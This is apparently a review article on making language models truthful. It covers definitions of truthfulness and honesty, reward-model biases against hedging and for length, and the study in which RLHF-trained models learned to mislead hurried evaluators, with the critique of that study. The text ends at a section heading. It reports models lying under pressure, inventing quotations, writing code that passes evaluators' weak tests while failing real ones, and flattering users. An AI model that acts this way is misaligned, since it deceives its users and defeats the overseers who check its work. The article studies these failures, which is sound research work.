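# Dialogue, cross-examination and stated uncertainty as means to more truthful language models

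## What counts as a truthful answer, and the proposal to use dialogue and stated uncertainty

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words it already has. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, and people ask them for medical, legal and historical facts as well as for drafts and code. Some of the answers are false, and often readers can't tell from the wording. An invented court case reads much like a real one, and a reader of a long answer may have to check dozens of claims to find the false one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still listed reducing false and invented output, which the field calls hallucination, as an unsolved research problem.

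Chat models may give false answers partly because developers train them to give answers that people approve of, and people can approve of an answer because it sounds right. Researchers have proposed two remedies. One is dialogue, in which a person or another model questions the assistant about its claims in the hope of exposing false ones. The other is to train the assistant to say how sure it is. Whether either remedy works depends on what counts as success, and everyday use of the words "truthful" and "honest" blurs relevant distinctions.

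### Truthfulness, honesty and negligence

The usual definitions go back to Owain Evans in *Truthful and honest AI*, an October 2021 call for funding applications. Evans calls a system truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements. An assistant asked for the capital of Australia passes if it names Canberra and fails if it names Sydney, regardless of what happened inside it. This standard is demanding, since even the best human experts make mistakes. Evans would be willing to count a system as truthful if it repeated a false expert consensus. But a system can also meet the standard easily by giving vague answers or refusing to answer.

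Evans uses "honesty" to mean asserting only what one believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round because that answer scores better in science quizzes.

The word "believes" makes this definition hard to apply. Evans asks whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, knows that the answer to a question is yes if it can predict that a scientist would say yes and a layperson would say no. According to *The Singapore Consensus*, honesty has no working definition when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

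Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The MASK Benchmark* by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody gives it a reason to answer otherwise. They assembled 1,500 test cases, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They asked the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and separately gave it a task in which a falsehood would be convenient. If what it said in the task contradicted its neutral answers, they counted a lie. Among the ten models in their main ranking, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match in order) but less honest (−0.60).

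The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Some of the contradictions may also not be lies in the ordinary sense. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it case by case. Some scenarios have the model write material that would deceive third parties, so a "lie" may partly measure obedience. The results do establish that knowing a fact does not guarantee stating it. The scoring does not count evasive replies as lies, which will matter for hedging, because a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score.

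*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), a broad survey, combines the two notions by defining honesty as the capacity to state both what one believes and what is accurate. Under that definition, a sincere mistake is a failure of honesty, and an improvement in honesty could mean that a model became better informed or only more candid.

Truthfulness and honesty, as concepts, don't distinguish falsehoods that a system could have avoided from those it could not. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI who had contributed to Evans's text, built his proposal around that distinction. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), he defined negligent falsehoods as statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false" where it should have been feasible for the system to understand this. For example, an assistant is negligent if a user pastes in a railway timetable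 showing that a train leaves at 9.40 and it replies that the train leaves at 9.15. An assistant that misunderstands a newly coined word, by contrast, makes what Evans calls a blameless error. A system can be both honest and negligent if it sincerely reports a false belief that it had the means to correct.

Taken literally, Hilton's definition makes negligence depend on how likely a statement was to be false, even if it turns out to be true. An assistant that guesses a stranger's birthday and states it as fact is negligent even the one time in 365 that it is right.

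Hilton's main reason for adding this third notion is that a falsehood may show only ignorance, which a tester can always find by asking harder questions. It is unreasonable to demand that a model never be wrong, but one can demand that it almost never assert what it was in a position to doubt. Hilton admits that this standard is vague, because somebody has to judge what the system could feasibly have known.

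### How developers make a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which word comes next at each point in a very large body of text. This objective favours what people write, whether or not it is true. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, showed this effect in the models of its day. It scored answers separately for being truthful and for being informative, and compared four models, each the largest of its family. On 83% of the questions, at least two of the four gave a false and informative answer. At least one gave a truthful answer on 74% of the questions, but at least one gave an answer that was both truthful and informative on only 45%. The difference comes from truthful answers that told the reader little. Larger models at first did worse on this test because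 they had picked up more misconceptions, but Ren and colleagues note that still larger ones later reversed the trend.

A pretrained model only continues text. To make it behave like an assistant, people write example conversations with good answers to a range of requests, and the developer trains the model further to imitate these examples.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. From many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. The chat model then answers a large number of requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers use a reward model because people could not score so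 many answers by hand.

In this last stage, training encourages truthfulness only through the raters' judgements. It discourages a kind of error when raters notice it and mark the answer down. An error they miss is not penalised, and is even rewarded if it makes the answer more pleasing. Much therefore depends on who the raters are. Evans distinguished skilled labellers, casual online workers doing small tasks, and ordinary users whose clicks serve as feedback, and asked how truthful a model each group could produce. He also suggested that models might tend towards falsehoods that most people approve of, such as popular misconceptions and comforting lies. Hilton was more hopeful for the near term. He expected training on human judgements to "go pretty far" towards truthfulness, though he already saw signs of breakdown in WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of web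 searches.

### The idea of calibration

Any remedy that relies on stated uncertainty needs a way to judge whether that uncertainty is appropriate. The standard measure is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. For example, a forecaster is calibrated at 70% if 70% of the claims they held with that confidence came true.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but these probabilities measure how likely a wording is to appear. Evans pointed out that the probability of the sentence "Next week it will rain" appearing is different from the probability that it will rain next week. Users care about the chance of rain, and would like the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, as a person would.

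Calibration does not measure knowledge. If exactly half the statements in a list are true, a model that answers "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell which are true. A useful model must also assign high confidence to true claims and low confidence to false ones, which requires some knowledge, if only of where its own knowledge ends.

### From a research call to a target

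Evans wrote his text for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that made "Truthful and honest AI" one of the directions in its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. His text names several techniques for making models more truthful. Two fairly conventional ones were training on text with high standards of evidence and letting the model consult outside sources. The text also names RLHF, with truthfulness among the criteria that raters apply.

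Evans also proposed training models to express uncertainty. When asked a hard question, the model should reply "I am not sure, but I think", followed by its claim and a figure such as 40% confidence. The stated uncertainty should reflect what the model itself knows, so the model should not hedge indiscriminately or copy the doubts of a particular human. Evans considered the idea "relatively unexplored" for language models and recommended starting with small experiments.

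His remaining suggestion was to let models play games that reward telling the truth. Most of the reward would come from the game, and less from a person's opinion of each answer. His main example was debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, human or machine, decides who wins. The hope is that making a false claim will make a model more likely to lose, because its opponent has every reason to attack the claim. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper from the same month by Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, added a simpler use of conversation called "truthfulness amplification". The user asks follow-up questions, and if the system is fairly truthful on each of them, the user is less likely to be misled overall.

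Hilton turned these ideas into a target. He described a text assistant that does a wide range of tasks about as well as its contemporaries and expresses uncertainty when a claim might not be true. In ordinary use, at most 0.1% of the claims it does not hedge should be negligent falsehoods. In addition, 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to get it to state a negligent falsehood without hedging in ten back-and-forth messages. He called the numbers indicative and open to revision.

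Even at a rate of 99.9%, about one answer in twenty will contain a negligent falsehood if each answer makes 50 unhedged claims and errors are independent. The conversational test is strict in a different way, because the questioner looks for weak spots that an average over ordinary requests can hide. Hilton thought the whole target could be reached without fundamental new insights, by combining WebGPT's methods with "some form of debate and adversarial training". Adversarial training means training the model on inputs that have made it fail.

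Hilton's 99.9% covers only unhedged claims, so an assistant could meet it by hedging everything. To prevent this, Hilton also required that the assistant not usually hedge where most people would find hedging unreasonable. This condition is sensible, but it makes human opinion the standard again.

One commenter on the post raised a different worry, that developers might get honest answers on 98% of questions and then treat the problem as 98% solved. The remaining 2% would include the cases that matter, which are far from anything in the training data. Hilton agreed that this could happen and that the value of the work might depend on avoiding it.

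### Three claims to test

The case for dialogue and stated uncertainty rests on three empirical claims:

- Approval-based rewards favour persuasion over truth. If so, people should find a model's answers more convincing after RLHF without the answers being correct correspondingly more often. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took up this problem in a talk in 2023.
- Questioning exposes false claims. If so, a person or a weaker model should reach the right verdict more often after a round of questions than after reading the answer alone.
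- Training on uncertainty makes statements more reliable. If so, stated confidence should match the frequency of being right, and flat falsehoods should become rarer without the correct answers disappearing along with them.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. If RLHF does make models persuasive, questioning may fail because a model that has learned to give convincing answers can also give them to follow-up questions. If questioning works, it helps the person who asks, in that conversation, but the model remains as likely to say the same false thing to the next user unless the developer feeds the result back into training. Training on uncertainty could succeed even if training for approval caused none of the problem, because a model can be overconfident for other reasons.

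Stating uncertainty can make a model more truthful by Evans's definition without adding to what it knows. A model that can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly makes 40 false statements if it states all its answers flatly. If it learns to mark exactly those 40 answers as doubtful, it makes none, because saying "I am not sure, but I think" does not assert what follows.

Something close to this has happened with real systems. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions that sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* puts the aim, a model should get as many right as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on it:

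| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 1% | 52% |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

Gpt-5-thinking-mini gave almost two thirds fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only slightly fewer correct ones. When it answered, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini, so it abstained mostly on questions that it would probably have got wrong. The two models differ in more than how readily they abstain, so this comparison can't isolate what caused the change.

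## Why human ratings reward long and confident answers

Raters' comparisons in RLHF record which answer they preferred but not why. A rater may have checked the facts, or may just have liked the layout or tone. Any feature that regularly predicts the raters' choices can affect the reward model's scores.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, state it in a form equivalent to this one, for answers A and B to the same question:

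P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one two points ahead wins 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question changes none of them. Comparisons therefore can't show how good an answer is in absolute terms. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) discusses this limit. If a rater compares two false answers and picks the neater one, that answer gets the higher score, and the data don't show that both were false.

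The developer then trains the chat model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting version. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus 0.5 points for an assertive tone. A guess that is 30% likely to be right then earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 points on average if the model asserts it, but only 0.3 if the model hedges. The 0.5-point advantage is the same however unlikely the guess is, so training always favours asserting it. If the reward also deducted a point for each asserted falsehood but nothing for hedged ones, the asserted guess would earn only 0.1 points on average, and training would favour hedging.

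Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a half-point advantage in reward means that the assertive version of an answer beats the hedged version in 62% of comparisons. But with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the assertive version by e^5, or about 148. A model that started out asserting this answer 10% of the time, and hedging it otherwise, would end up asserting it 94% of the time.

Length can affect the reward in the same way. If raters choose longer answers more often, extra words raise the reward whether or not they add information.

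### Schulman's argument in 2023

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, John Schulman argued in his talk "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT" that part of the problem begins before RLHF, when the model imitates example answers. Suppose the model is trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. This teaches it to report facts it has learned if it picked up the title in pretraining, but to make up an answer if it didn't. The people who write the examples usually don't know which facts the model has learned, so they can't easily avoid this. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model imitates the answers of a larger one.

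He was fairly optimistic about short questions, because models seemed able to estimate whether they knew the answer. Examples could teach a model how to express doubt or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning could then teach it when to do so. The second step, however, needs a reward that reflects how wrong an answer is. The reward model that OpenAI used at the time predicted which of two answers was better, but gave no useful signal of how much better or more correct it was.

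The Bradley-Terry formula supports Schulman's point. A large gap between two scores means raters consistently choose the same answer. The gap can be large for a trivial improvement that every rater notices, and it is zero for a dangerous error that nobody notices.

Long answers make this worse because they usually mix true and false statements. In an extreme case, 100 lines of code may contain a single error. Raters may also lack the information they need to check a claim. Schulman concluded that RLHF rested on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right".

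### What raters overlook and what they mark down

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much factual errors matter to raters. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. A separate group gave the same texts an overall quality score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

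Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that a model had written for a different request, to check that they were paying attention. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the mismatch didn't affect whether its statements were true. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression early and that this affects how they judge particular errors.

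In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, missing more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. An assertive falsehood can therefore be rated higher both because raters like its tone and because they mistake it for a correct answer.

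Some of this evidence can be explained in other ways. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues note that either could influence the other, since a good answer may seem more assertive.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined how raters judged hedges and emphatic certainty in four comparison datasets used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The researchers had expected raters to favour emphatic certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", but it too was slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain statements to both.

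These differences are small, and hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests of nine chat models from 2023, which asked the models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who marks down hedges will therefore often be marking down a wrong answer. To tell whether raters dislike doubt or error, researchers have to change the wording and keep the answer the same.

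### How reward models score doubt

Researchers can test how wording affects a reward model's scores by submitting the same answer in several wordings. Zhou and colleagues first gave OpenAssistant's public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply that leads another by as much as plain openings led hedged ones would be preferred in more than 99% of comparisons, whereas the bias in the human data was slight. But an opening without an answer is an unusual input, so the gap may be smaller for complete answers.

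In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues appended confidence scores to pairs of complete answers from RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones. They tested a conventional reward model and a chat model whose probabilities can serve as a reward. Without confidence scores, both models could tell the better answers from the worse ones. When the same answer appeared with different confidence scores, both models gave the more confident version a higher reward, whether the answer was the good one or the bad one.

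Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of hedging in *One Bias After Another*. They measured the accuracy of five reward models as how often each scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, using four sets of questions on school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer, but not the incorrect one, lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

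Accuracy fell by between 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model, which was already near chance and had little accuracy to lose, and 30.6 points for the smallest of the newer models. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, lost 27.1 points. On the mathematics questions, it scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged incorrect one only 26.5% of the time.

A reward model may reasonably score a correct answer higher without a hedge. It should score an incorrect answer higher with one, but the models usually didn't. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of an incorrect answer higher between 0.7% and 10% of the time, depending on the question set. The one clear exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on one of the four sets.

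These results show a bias in the reward models, but they don't show how much of it came from the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with human raters for other features. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. People then judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

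Bharadwaj and colleagues found a possible source of these biases in the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn to favour such a feature more strongly than people do when they see it in isolation. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Vagueness matters for truthfulness because vague statements are hard to prove false, and the researchers suggest that raters may penalise them less for that reason.

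### Whether the preference for length tracks content

Raters can have good reason to prefer long answers. A longer answer may cover more of the question, include the reasoning or mention an exception that a short one leaves out. If so, a reward model that favours length is partly measuring something readers want, and removing the preference would do harm.

Fein and colleagues tested this on school mathematics, where an answer can be longer without being more correct. For each problem they collected an incorrect solution of about 184 words on average and a correct one of about 171. They then had a language model expand the correct solution to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

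| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Expanded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older OpenAssistant reward model favoured length so strongly that it seemed good at mathematics when the correct answer was long. The four newer models did worse on the longer solutions, apparently because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Some of the best public reward models therefore no longer favour padding, as reward models are often said to do.

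Yet on RewardBench 2, a newer and more varied test, the same four models still gave higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The OpenAssistant model's correlation was 0.61. Models that penalise padding in one setting but score longer answers higher in another may be responding partly to the extra content that longer answers often contain. The correlations alone can't rule out a remaining bias towards length.

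Other surface features can also carry real information. Hosking and colleagues counted fewer factual errors in texts with more complex language, although crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed with complexity. In that sample, a rater who trusted complex language would have been right more often than not. But when training rewards such features themselves, the model can produce longer or more learned-sounding text without the content that used to come with it.

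### Attempts to correct the reward

One approach is to change the reward model after training. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers before scoring it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for hedged and plain answers, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from each new answer's list before the model scored it.

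The correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging. Hedging the correct answer had lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and after the correction its effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also rewarded doubt more selectively. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged one. After the correction it did so 65.4% of the time on questions it could already rank correctly, and 33.7% of the time on questions it got wrong. The same method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

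Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained reward models on extra comparisons in which a vague, padded or otherwise altered answer is labeled as the worse one. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery. The original models had favored those two features no more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected them.

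Penalizing length can also shorten answers as intended but make a model worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues used RLHF to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and subtracted points from the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word). They compared no penalty with penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, repeating each setting four times. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the highest. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have missed these problems.

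Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Reward models tend to score answers higher without hedges, and hedges add words, so a length penalty further rewards leaving them out. A length penalty might also encourage flattery. In 14,375 responses by eight language models to people describing personal conflicts, those that endorsed the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

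In the runs without a penalty, RLHF left stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels. A biased reward model therefore doesn't always make the models trained on it more confident, and the size of the effect may depend on the starting model and on how strongly training optimizes for reward. The experiment trained one small model against one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how common it is.

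These biases are hard to correct partly because developers often check corrections on a fixed collection of answers, but training changes which answers the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only on the fixed collection can always tell a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every answer. They did so by constructing four cases that look identical on the fixed collection and differ only in the model that training starts from.

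They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to establish that the correction worked. Twelve examined answers produced under the corrected reward and found an improvement, but did not report what happened to the other features. None measured how confident those answers sounded. The survey included Fein and colleagues' own length correction, which improved results with four of five reward models and worsened them with the fifth. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. These tests could still miss changes in features that nobody measured.

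## Whether training for approval makes answers more convincing than correct

A reward model's biases harm truthfulness only if training with it makes a language model give answers that mislead people. To test this, researchers have to compare the language model before and after training, and measure separately how often its answers are correct and how often people accept them.

### WebGPT and the choice of sources

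In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and needed answers of about a paragraph. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll and copy passages, which it then cited in its answer. The researchers required citations to make the raters' work easier. Checking whether a quoted passage supports a claim is easier than finding out independently why, for example, some words count as swear words.

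The team first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 examples of people using the browser to answer questions. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward. This method, best-of-n sampling, optimises for the reward without changing the model. Raters preferred the chosen answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, counting ties as half.

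On TruthfulQA, the best WebGPT system gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time, beating GPT-3 on both measures. The improvement can't all be attributed to training for human approval, because GPT-3 had to answer without a browser. For long answers, Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. They therefore had good evidence that people liked the long answers, but only indirect evidence that the answers were more often true.

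The WebGPT researchers also warned that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. A passage can support a claim word for word and still come from an unreliable page. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". The researchers picked this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures were. They saw an early sign of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

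Citations also made the answers look more authoritative. Nakano and colleagues warned that people might therefore rely too much on the answers, even if false statements had become rarer. They suggested that debate, with models trained to find evidence for and against a claim, might remedy one-sided sourcing.

### A test with hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training affects people's judgement. They wanted to know whether a model could learn to mislead people from a reward that nobody designed to encourage deception. In earlier demonstrations, researchers had usually produced misleading behaviour on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive or training it on deliberately flawed code. Wen and colleagues used two tasks with answers they could check.

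The first task was QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers cut the four answer options for each question to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The researchers used two models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and first trained them on example solutions.

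For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments from an earlier debate experiment on the same test, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit requests and compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Full correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

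After the model was trained, 35 people experienced in reading and question answering judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no judge knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

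| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Summaries of the work often give the main result as increases of 24.1% and 18.3%. These are percentage-point differences in the last column, for the first reading reward and for programming, and they measure how much more often evaluators accepted a wrong answer after RLHF. Wen and colleagues calculated them only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase comes from how the model presented its errors rather than how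 many it made. With the first reading reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

Less effort does not explain why the evaluators did worse. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions. On programs, they spent slightly longer checking the RLHF model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the model before RLHF) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the reward used in training, made more errors on the RLHF model's answers than on the earlier model's.

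The evaluators' comments and the models' answers suggest how RLHF changed the models. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before RLHF, that evidence was sometimes irrelevant to the answer, and the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it made up quotations with plausible statistics and argued for the same option throughout. The programming model's code became harder to read after RLHF because it had fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators then had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the original tests. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the original tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

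Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness rose, and wrong answers were much less convincing than under the imperfect rewards. The reading model's explanations were generally unpersuasive because nothing rewarded them, so evaluators often chose "unsure". This comparison covers only 160 of the 250 questions, but it is good evidence that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the effect.

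### What the reward model could not see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, re-examined the code and cast doubt on how far the reading results apply to ordinary RLHF. It found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the story. Wen and colleagues' list of training inputs matches this for the reward model trained on judgements of arguments. Without the story, a reward model can't check a quotation or a plot detail, so it can only score how plausible the argument sounds.

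The model in training also saw little of each story, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o can be wrong, but with the full stories it chose the right option more than 90% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same option about 98% of the time, as one might expect of a model that can't find the answer and is rewarded for arguing well.

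They then gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a model that can take in much longer texts. They also had the model reason before it chose an option, and gave the reward model more detailed instructions, including how to treat unverified quotations. Accuracy now rose during RLHF to between 70% and 72%. They report starting accuracies of 36% for the training run and 49% in a comparison where the original model scored 52%. The 49% figure is the better baseline because it allows a like-for-like comparison, and it makes the gain about 23 points. The 36% figure is well below chance for a question with two options, possibly because many early answers broke off before naming one.

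To find out which change mattered, they kept the newer model and the new instructions but again withheld the full story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they repeated the original experiment. The missing story alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, which also depended on the model or the instructions, and the experiment doesn't show which of those two mattered.

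Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human study. Their result shows that RLHF can make a model more accurate on this task when the reward model can check the text. It doesn't show that the remaining wrong answers, nearly 30%, had become easier to spot, since a model can become more accurate and also get better at defending its errors.

The programming experiment had less serious faults. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward also worked as Wen and colleagues described, checking two simple tests and ignoring the rest. The programming result is therefore the more reliable of the two, although it comes from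 ten evaluators and the increase in their error rates only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

In a reply published alongside the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately left out the story to imitate raters who have too little time to check a long text. They said they had intended the reward to be flawed, but had not intended, instructed or trained the model to deceive people. They defended the shortened stories by saying that training software commonly truncates text, but conceded that the leading companies may have enough computing power to avoid this.

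Their first point is partly right. Raters do approve answers about documents they haven't read, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn from that. But a hurried rater can still look up one quotation, as the evaluators in the human study could, and this reward model couldn't. A shortage of raters' time also doesn't explain why the model in training couldn't read the story. The reading experiment is best taken as evidence about an extreme case, in which the model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check whether it has. Under those conditions, training did make wrong answers more convincing. Chandna and colleagues dispute that these experiments show how strong the effect is in ordinary training, but not that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

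### Rewarding persuasion directly

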